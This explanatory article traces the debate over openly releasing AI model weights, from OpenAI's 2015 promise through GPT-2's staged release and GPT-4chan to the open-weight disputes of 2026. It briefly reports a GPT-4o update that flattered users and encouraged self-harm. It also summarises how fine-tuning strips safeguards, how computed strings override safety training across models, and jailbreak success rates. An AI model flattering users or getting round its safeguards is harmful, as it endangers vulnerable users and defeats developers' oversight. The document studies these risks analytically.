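# Expert and public opinion on open-sourcing AGI, and how expert commentary shaped news coverage of AI risk

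## What open release means and why it divides experts

Open release means publishing an artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights or code so that anyone can download and run the model. Researchers, company executives and commentators have argued for more than a decade over whether developers should do this with their most powerful systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Supporters think open release keeps a few companies from controlling the technology, while critics think it gives dangerous tools to people whom nobody can then stop. The press has carried both warnings to the public and lawmakers.

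### What a download contains

A language model is a set of files made up mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a program adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well at its task. Running the model also requires an architecture (code that lays out the structure the numbers fit into) and inference code (the program that uses both to turn inputs into outputs). *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that other developers can easily write the inference code. So a company that publishes the weights and architecture has in effect published the model.

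Training a model's weights costs far more than running them. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2, a language model released in July 2023. Its weights took up about 129 gigabytes, roughly the size of a large video game, and could run on two processors rented for a total of about $4 an hour. The largest open models are now much bigger. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* puts a recent Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot at 2.8 trillion parameters, about forty times as many as Llama 2 had, so running it takes much more hardware. Many smaller open models can run on a laptop.

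People can use a closed model only through the developer's website, app, or API (a connection through which other software sends requests). The weights stay on the company's computers. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. A company can also change a closed model overnight or withdraw it.

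Someone who has downloaded a model faces none of this. They can run it offline, keep confidential data on their own servers, study its internals, delete its filters and give copies away. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on extra data. This can add abilities or remove safeguards. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models too, but those companies can inspect the training data first.

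### Open weights and open source

All of that requires only open weights, a release in which anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter the model. Open source AI has a stricter definition, written by the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under it, everyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must therefore release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data themselves can stay private, a compromise that people still dispute. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes one camp that regards training data as the equivalent of source code and another that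 points to privacy, consent and licensing.

Well-known releases often fall short of the definition. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and banned using the model's outputs to train other language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and explained its training methods, but did not disclose the training data. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) counted 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open "in some fashion".

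Reporters and researchers use the words loosely too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) uses "open-source" in its title but calls the model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, open-weight in the text. Seger and colleagues also used "open-source" for anything the public can download for free, because licence clauses are hard to enforce on a downloaded model and a person planning serious harm will not care about them.

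Releasing only a model's weights carries most of the risk that critics fear but provides only part of the transparency that supporters praise. People can misuse a model with little more than its weights, but those trying to scrutinize it also benefit from the data and training code, which developers tend to keep back. James Landay makes a version of this complaint in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

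### AGI and the models people actually release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, defines AGI as a "hypothetical" system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. This is a stricter standard than equaling human performance on "a wide range" of tasks. People disagree about whether any released model counts as AGI, partly because they define the term differently.

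Because there is no agreed AGI to argue over, people have applied arguments first made about AGI to weaker models. Those arguments don't always carry over, so it matters which system an expert had in mind when giving a warning. Seger and colleagues, for example, wrote about "highly capable" models, which they defined as performing a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. That is close to a definition of AGI. They wrote that the models of 2023 arguably had not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks, and that open-sourcing had so far done substantial net good. But they argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially", and that it was prudent to assume the very next generation might be among them. A hasty reader could easily mistake this warning about future models for a judgment on Llama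 2.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that this did not prove the models were safe. They have a point, because open models keep matching the abilities of closed ones after a short delay. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, while earlier open models had trailed by six to ten. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's testing body, CAISI, found a similar gap in general ability, rating the model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. If a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold, an open one will probably follow within a year.

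### The case for holding back

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it makes a decision for everyone before anyone knows all that the model can do. Anyone with a copy can then strip the model's safeguards and train it for harmful uses in private. If models become able to help a novice make a pathogen or bring down a power grid, one bad release could be enough to cause a disaster, and no patch or law would bring the files back. A developer who waits can still release the weights later.

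Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, a group that includes people at the Center for AI Safety and the open-model host Hugging Face, compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). After an update to the closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

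Safeguards on open models are easy to remove. Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Safeguards that developers train into the weights hold up better, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any of them, and they note that people have already shared thousands of text models with the safeguards disabled. A well-meaning user can also undo safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for another purpose. Open weights can also help people bypass the safeguards on closed models. Researchers used the weights of open models to compute strings of characters that override a model's safety training, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

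Defenders of openness often reply that open-source software is more secure because many people find and fix its flaws. Seger and colleagues doubt that this applies to AI models. A software flaw can usually be fixed completely, and automatic updates then deliver the fix. A flaw in a model may take long research to correct, and the correction is rarely complete. Users also have less incentive to update a model, since a software patch protects them but a safety patch for a model mostly takes abilities away, so they may prefer the old version. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness in AI favours attackers.

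Critics also worry that open release helps rivals catch up faster, because anyone who downloads a model can build on training that someone else has already done. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models had been put to Chinese military use even though the licence prohibited it. The worry about rivals seems the weakest of the critics' concerns, because rivals can also learn from closed models by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), and by 2026 Chinese companies were themselves the main publishers of open weights.

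### The case for openness

If only a handful of companies hold the weights of the best models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for which purposes, and how much outsiders learn when something goes wrong. This concentration of control is itself a danger, and a greater one if AI becomes as powerful as the critics expect. Open weights let thousands of strangers look for flaws, let universities and small firms build without permission, and let a hospital or a small country run a model that no supplier can switch off.

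Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes this argument while granting that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper and now works at the Tony Blair Institute, has called preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*. The proposed substitutes for open release address this argument least well. In 2023 Seger and colleagues suggested giving independent auditors privileged access, paying bounties for reports of safety problems, and staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller or restricted versions first and watches for misuse. Those measures could supply much of the outside scrutiny, but the company would still hold the weights.

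The other benefits are more practical. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Nvidia and Mozilla, argues that competition lowers prices and that customers who hold the weights avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. A researcher named Nagle told MIT Sloan that a model on a company's own servers does not send data elsewhere, so companies are wrong to fear that open models will expose their data. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

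Some supporters say instead that restriction would fail. The opinion article in Tech Policy Press points out that two million open models are already on Hugging Face and that most laboratories publishing the strongest ones are beyond the US government's reach. This may well be right, but it is an argument about what one government can achieve, and it doesn't settle whether a developer should publish.

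### Where they actually disagree

Experts agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. The signatories of the Microsoft letter concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, calls open-weight models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities.

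Experts disagree mostly about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers, and gives biology as an example. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccinating a population takes years even when all goes well. The letter's argument is strongest in computer security, where a tool that finds a vulnerability also helps fix it, and Amodei's is strongest in biology. Two experts can therefore disagree about "open models" while thinking of different harms. Experts also disagree about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

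Money is also a factor in the disagreement. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many signatories of the letter sell chips or computing to those who run open ones. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi sees important arguments for openness but thinks interests largely drive the debate.

### Framing, and how experts reach the press

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an event to stress, and it suggests to readers what the problem is and who should act. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. One newspaper runs the headline "Free AI download hands criminals an expert hacker", and another runs "Free AI tool helps small hospitals find security holes first". Both headlines may be accurate. Readers of the first story will think of misuse and wonder why the government allowed the release, while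 readers of the second will think of hospitals that could not afford protection and may wonder why anyone would object.

Real headlines show a similar split. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* appeared within two months of Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

Much of the material for such stories is expert commentary, meaning statements to the press or public by people presented as authorities, including academics, company researchers, executives and think-tank staff. Who controls the wording depends on how the commentary reaches reporters. In an interview, the reporter chooses the expert and the sentence to print. Testimony to lawmakers goes on the public record, where any reporter can quote it. In an opinion article, the expert argues at length, subject to an editor. The signatories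 of an open letter settle the text among themselves, and the list of names is a large part of the news. Another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came four days after the one on open weights and was signed by 1,324 employees of AI companies, according to a count quoted by Willison (2026).

Experts have the most control over their message when they speak through company announcements, and they usually have a stake in the issue. On 27 July 2026 Amodei set out Anthropic's position in a post on the company's website, and Axios covered it the same day in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) covered the same dispute but focused on the company's isolation. In September, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*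 that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's newest open model between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never got past Claude's. They also acknowledged that the model's abilities could help defenders. Within weeks, MIT Technology Review covered the warning in an article about the fight over open models.

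## OpenAI's 2015 promise to share its work, and the first critics

The argument over publishing AGI is older than OpenAI. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard presented a paper on open source AI at the first AGI conference in 2008, and a small survey of AGI researchers touched on the subject a year later. Nobody had anything close to an AGI to publish at the time, and only a few specialists discussed the question.

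### An early case for open-source AGI

Two of those specialists were trying to build an AGI in public. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, drew their examples from OpenCog, an open-source project Ben Goertzel co-founded. They thought nobody could guarantee that an AGI would be "Friendly", meaning that it would act with human benefit in mind, and that people could only improve the odds. They believed that developing AGI in the open would probably help, but they called this an intuition.

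Their main reason was distrust of any elite group that claims to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also expected outsiders to find flaws that a closed team would miss. They doubted secrecy would keep an AGI out of bad hands, since the team's leaders might be corrupted, outsiders might seize the work, or a member might defect with it.

Goertzel and Pitt accepted that terrorists could copy an open project and build something destructive. But they pointed out that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public and that terrorist groups made little use of it, because their recruits tend to lack the engineering skills. They admitted that nobody could measure how much safety this provides. This part of their case has weakened the most since then, because a capable AI model can supply the missing skills. Their distrust of elites doesn't share this weakness,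 and supporters of open release still rely on it.

One of their nine recommendations was to develop AGI sooner, before there was enough technical infrastructure for people with little interest in ethics to rush ahead by brute force. The critics who followed instead wanted more time before anyone built AGI.

### What OpenAI's founders said

On 11 December 2015 a group of entrepreneurs and researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit research company with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledged funding. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The statement did not use the phrase "open source", and its specific commitments were modest. OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world.

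The wording was once more cautious. On launch day, Conn (2015) copied the statement in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, the phrase is "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from the version on OpenAI's website today, and it is unclear when OpenAI removed it.

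The founders went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quotes in *Should AI Be Open?* Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually and said, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Musk called it an excellent question and said they had debated it quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else would be far worse, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. The founders had reached this view over dinner before the launch, according to an account quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023).

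In its first days, OpenAI encouraged publication in its written statements. The critics mostly responded to a broader promise Altman made in conversation, to share everything with everyone.

### Alexander's race between two doctors

Six days after the launch, Alexander replied that the founders were worried about the wrong danger. He argued that if Dr. Evil could really control the first superintelligent AI, that would be good news, because the hard part is getting such a system to do what anyone wants.

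Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two other developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and is willing to test it for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests saves time. Alexander had hoped for an unfair race, in which the best researchers would join Dr. Good and put that team far ahead. Open release removes that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

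How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. If it moves slowly from below human ability to above it, the world will contain many AIs of similar strength, and people will have time to adjust them. Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which a crude system becomes superhuman within weeks, leaving no time for many AIs to balance each other. He argued partly from evolution, saying it took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons.

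It also depends on the control problem, which is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. When a mapping program directs drivers off a cliff, Google patches it. A much more capable system might resist the patch, so its makers would need to get the design right beforehand, and Dr. Amoral won't take the time to do that.

Alexander then addressed the fear of concentrated power. He argued that Microsoft once looked unbeatable before competitors overtook it, and that governments can break up a company that grows too strong. In his view, a company could overpower the American government only if its AI improved too quickly for the government to react, and open release is most dangerous in that same situation.

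This is a good reply to the fear of a sudden seizure of power, but a weaker one to the fear of a slower seizure. A company could build up its position over many years with a government's help, or the government itself could hold the AI. Progress since 2015 has been closer to Alexander's slow case than to a jump within weeks, which favours the founders' argument, although the last stretch before AGI could still be faster.

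### Bostrom and the leader's spare time

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the same worry more carefully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in a journal in 2017. He began by distinguishing the things a developer might share: source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, information about what its systems can do, and its goals and plans.

Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He thought openness about goals was generally good too, since rivals who expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, but it might also encourage a race. He found openness about source code and science the hardest to judge.

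In the short term he favoured sharing even those. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so sharing it would let more people benefit, and a lab that chose on its own to be more open would probably speed up progress. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the near term.

To assess the long-term impact of openness, Bostrom looked at its effect on two problems. One was the control problem, and the other, which he called the political problem, was how to get whoever holds powerful AI to use it for the common good. Openness could affect both by speeding up AI, though he thought this effect was fairly small. Speed matters more to someone who puts people alive today first, since almost 1% of them die each year and advanced AI might save some. Openness could also bring in outsiders to check safety, which would help because developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more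 easily than about its abilities. But he gave the most weight to a third effect, that openness would make the race to develop advanced AI closer.

If every lab has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. Bostrom supposed that once the rest of an AI works, it takes another six months to build and test a way to control it. A leader with rivals close behind can't spend those six months without losing the lead to a less careful lab. It also can't keep the lead if it adopts a safety measure that makes its AI run a hundred times slower.

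As a hypothetical example, suppose a careful lab is nine months ahead and needs Bostrom's six months for safety work. It finishes with three months to spare. If the lab had published its code all along and its lead were only three months, a rival would catch up when the safety work was half done.

With these numbers, sharing changes the outcome only if the safety work takes between three and nine months. A lab that needs two months can share everything and still finish in time, while one that needs a year would run out of time even if it kept its work secret. If outside researchers who read the published code cut the six months to three, the open lab would just finish in time. The argument therefore depends on how long safety work takes, which Bostrom only supposed to be six months, and on how much outsiders shorten it.

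The number of rivals matters too. Suppose each rival lab near the front has an independent 10% chance of being willing to skip safety work. The chance that at least one is willing is 19% with two such rivals and 65% with ten.

Bostrom's analysis probably understates the effect of publishing weights, which he didn't discuss separately. He assumed that differences in computing power and data would still separate labs with the same code, but anyone who downloads a trained model benefits from the computing power and data used to train it.

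Bostrom also doubted Altman's idea that many AIs would keep each other in check. AIs built from the same published design could all have the same flaw. Even if AIs did balance each other, they might not look after humans. Bostrom observed that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them.

### The replies about concentrated power

Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander in March of that year with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted public opinion to turn against "secret, large-scale AI projects", and he believed that the first human-level AI would require large-scale computing. If so, Dr. Amoral would need much more than downloaded code, and the most likely builders of AGI are the large organizations whose secrecy Hibbard opposed. This reply is strong when a lab publishes only code, but weaker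 when it publishes weights, because the expensive training is already done.

Viktoriya Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. She noted that people working on AI safety disagreed among themselves about openness.

Bostrom took this fear seriously as well. He agreed that openness has the advantage of making it less likely that one developer will monopolize the benefits of AI, but he described a case in which it could do the opposite. Suppose powerful hardware is already widespread and only one idea is missing. If all the other ideas are public, a tiny group that finds the last one could end up in control, whereas if developers had kept their ideas secret, only a large organization could have assembled them all.

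Bostrom was also uneasy about a world with many independent powers. Like Amodei in 2026, he worried that attack might be easier than defence in biology, in which case every additional group with the technology would make a disaster more likely. He thought this risk outweighed the benefit of spreading power, at least for someone whose main aim is to avoid human extinction. Someone who fears tyranny more than extinction could accept his reasoning and still choose openness.

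### How the press covered the launch

MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the announcement, quoted OpenAI's mission and named its backers. It added that AI seemed far from matching even a toddler's intelligence. Fortune (2015) contrasted OpenAI with research that ultimately serves commercial interests. The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research* reported OpenAI's plans to share its work and patents.

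Some coverage was more sceptical. Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, repeated a colleague's complaint that OpenAI had plenty of technology celebrities but no policymakers or consumer advocates. Lashinsky cited Bostrom only for a general warning about superintelligence, and contrasted it with the more hopeful view of the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. In a press comment of 15 December, reproduced by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), the philosopher Patrick Lin asked who would get to define a good outcome for humanity.

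The fear of misuse did reach the press, since Levy asked the founders about it. The argument that sharing would help careless developers catch up appears in neither Lashinsky's article nor MIT Technology Review's, and circulated mainly on blogs and specialist websites. The Future of Life Institute republished Alexander's essay. A personal blog post, *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015), asked whether anyone would open-source nuclear bombs in the hope that the good owners would outnumber the bad. A later forum post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that OpenAI was making it easier for others to become close competitors of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), a reading list for programmers, briefly mentioned Bostrom's paper.

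A handful of articles can't show what the whole press did, but timing probably explains some of the difference. The founders gave reporters interviews and an announcement with famous names and a large sum of money all at once, and Alexander's essay came out after the first stories had run.

### From sharing AI to sharing its benefits

In January 2016, within a month of OpenAI's launch, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman. He was replying to a message that linked to Alexander's essay. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, Sutskever considered a hard takeoff in which safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. He wrote that open-sourcing everything would then make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

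Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He argued that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup."

The public learned of this only in March 2024, when OpenAI published the email in response to a lawsuit from Musk. For eight years, outsiders had debated a policy of full openness that OpenAI's leaders had privately agreed was temporary. Bostrom had recognized that a lab could safely share its early work, which would spread anyway, and stop sharing before the critical stage. But he also saw that if a lab can stop whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share advanced AI, and that guarantee was a main reason for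 wanting openness.

OpenAI's public language changed more gradually. In 2015 it wanted to distribute AI itself. By the time it had 60 researchers and engineers, it described its mission as building safe AGI and distributing AGI's *benefits* as widely and evenly as possible, which a company can do without releasing the model's weights. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. The first prominent example was GPT-2, a language model it held back in 2019.

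In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4 without saying how it had built the model, Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much. If AGI was going to be as powerful as OpenAI believed, he said, open-sourcing it made no sense. But he also said that, for the moment, competition was a bigger reason than safety to keep GPT-4's details private. Alexander and Bostrom had given a safety argument for secrecy, but by 2023 OpenAI also had a product to protect from competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason is behind a given decision. The reversal was only partial, since OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025.

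Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he accused Altman and a deputy of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. After three weeks of testimony, the jury deliberated for two hours on 18 May and found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict did not settle whether anything the founders said in 2015 obliged OpenAI to share its work.

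## The disputes over withholding GPT-2 and releasing GPT-4chan, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI first acted on its new caution about publishing in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating a modest danger. Three years later, a YouTuber trained a model called GPT-4chan on hateful forum posts and put it online for anyone to download. Hundreds of people condemned the release, saying the YouTuber had ignored an obvious danger.

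### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, posted on 14 February 2019, introduced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening coherently for a page or more. OpenAI admitted that a good sample usually took a few tries and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

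OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2, and code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but thought the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

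In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called "staged release", and the four versions came out over nine months.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and text-generating code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | First study of the social impacts, and a template agreement for sharing models |
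| November | 1.5 billion | Updated study and a better detector of generated text |

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replication but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that replication was feasible.

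When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August. By then, withholding GPT-2 was doing little to limit access to such models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### What OpenAI wrote and what the headlines added

OpenAI wrote in its February announcement that it was withholding the model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It called the decision an experiment and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement.

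Many people remember a firmer statement. In 2026 a forum user, surprisetalk (2026), re-shared a February 2019 Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*, which attributes the verdict to the company. The Next Web reported the full release on 5 November 2019 under the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), followed by "It's out now". Synced, a specialist publication, reported it the same day under a headline with no verdict, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

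OpenAI itself feared misuse and decided to withhold GPT-2. The press added the word "scary" and turned a tentative precaution into a flat judgment that the model was dangerous. The paraphrase was understandable, since a company that withholds something for fear of misuse seems to think it dangerous. But it left out OpenAI's doubts and made the later release look like an admission that the danger had never been real, when OpenAI had planned from the start to revisit the decision.

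### Publicity stunt or useful practice

In August 2019 MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered the decision to withhold GPT-2 a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The critics suspected hype because OpenAI was advertising the power of a model that outsiders couldn't test. They also objected that without the data, training code or weights, other researchers could not easily reproduce the results, and that those at universities were least able to afford to train their own copy.

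Some evidence supported the complaint about hype. OpenAI's follow-up study, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), looked at online forums where people discussed misusing GPT-2. The researchers believed that media attention had prompted those discussions, which had declined by mid-May. So the warning itself seems to have interested some would-be abusers, though they showed little technical understanding.

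Another objection was that defenders needed the models. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built GROVER, a similar model that generates fake news, and argued that such a generator was also the best detector of its own output. But Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector built from RoBERTa, a model that doesn't generate text, did better than one built from a GPT-2 model of the same size. This weakens the argument that detection requires releasing the generator, although researchers still need many sample outputs to train a detector.

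OpenAI defended its decision mostly by pointing to the future. It said GPT-2 might be an early sign of concerns that would grow, and that AI researchers would eventually have to settle when to publish, as biologists and computer security experts had long been trying to do. A mistake with GPT-2 would do little harm, so it was a good model to practise on. This seems right about the first few months, but is less convincing as a reason to wait until November. The argument also leaves out the risk that practising in public makes people take the next warning less seriously.

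### What the follow-up study found

Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation, and consulted security experts. They found people discussing misuse and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse of GPT-2 and no sign that anyone was sharing malicious code. They concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. They could say much less about governments and sophisticated criminals, whose work is hard to observe, though they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

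It was easier to measure whether readers believed the generated text. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain first tested fake news stories that a person had picked as the most readable of a larger batch. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger models about 75%. OpenAI also reported in August that 72% of one group judged the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

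In a second test, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and no one selected the best ones. For each model, about 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. One reader complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected their story was fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it.

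The difference in credibility score between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the full one. This is an argument about marginal risk, since the 774-million model was already public. Staged release can make such arguments too easy, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next, and small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The credibility score rose by 0.84 from the 355-million model to the full one, more than four times the increase from the 774-million model. The test also used only one news story, and readers can find a story credible without changing their minds because of it.

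To test a different danger, partners at the Middlebury Institute, who study terrorism and extremism, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts. The model quickly learned the vocabulary and produced fairly consistent propaganda. Fine-tuning also made the output much harder for GROVER to detect.

OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the flagged posts would have been written by people.

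### GPT-4chan and the condemnation letter

On 3 June 2022 the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a video about his model GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of the message site 4chan, where many users express racist and misogynist views. He then had bots post the model's output on the same board without saying they were bots, and they made more than 30,000 posts in a few days. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student who was critical of the project, gives a detailed account in the online AI magazine The Gradient (2022).

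Kilcher also published the model on the hosting site Hugging Face. The model's documentation warned that it would probably produce hate speech and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed it.

One of OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019 was that people would use it to automate abusive posts, and one person had now automated such posts with a freely available model. The fear was reasonable, though it came true later than the 2019 announcement might suggest and on a board where abuse was already normal.

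The safety researcher and doctor Lauren Oakden-Rayner argued that no research ethics board would approve such an experiment on people who hadn't consented, some probably teenagers. Oakden-Rayner wanted Hugging Face to give the model only to researchers who registered and explained their plans, as medical databases do. Kilcher asked for a concrete example of harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. He told The Verge that the project was a "prank" and that users of the board expected bots and foul language.

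Kilcher's challenge was another argument about marginal risk, and it cited GPT-2, which OpenAI had once withheld, as a model everyone already had. Kurenkov replied that a ready-made hate speech model saves an abuser work, and that a lack of documented harm within days proves very little. He compared the release to publishing a malware toolkit and calling it harmless because nobody had yet reported an attack. Kurenkov has the stronger argument on whether the release helped abusers, though neither side measured how much. He accepted that the model might help research on detecting hate speech, but pointed out that Kilcher could have sent it to researchers on request, as Kilcher was already doing with the logs of the bots' conversations.

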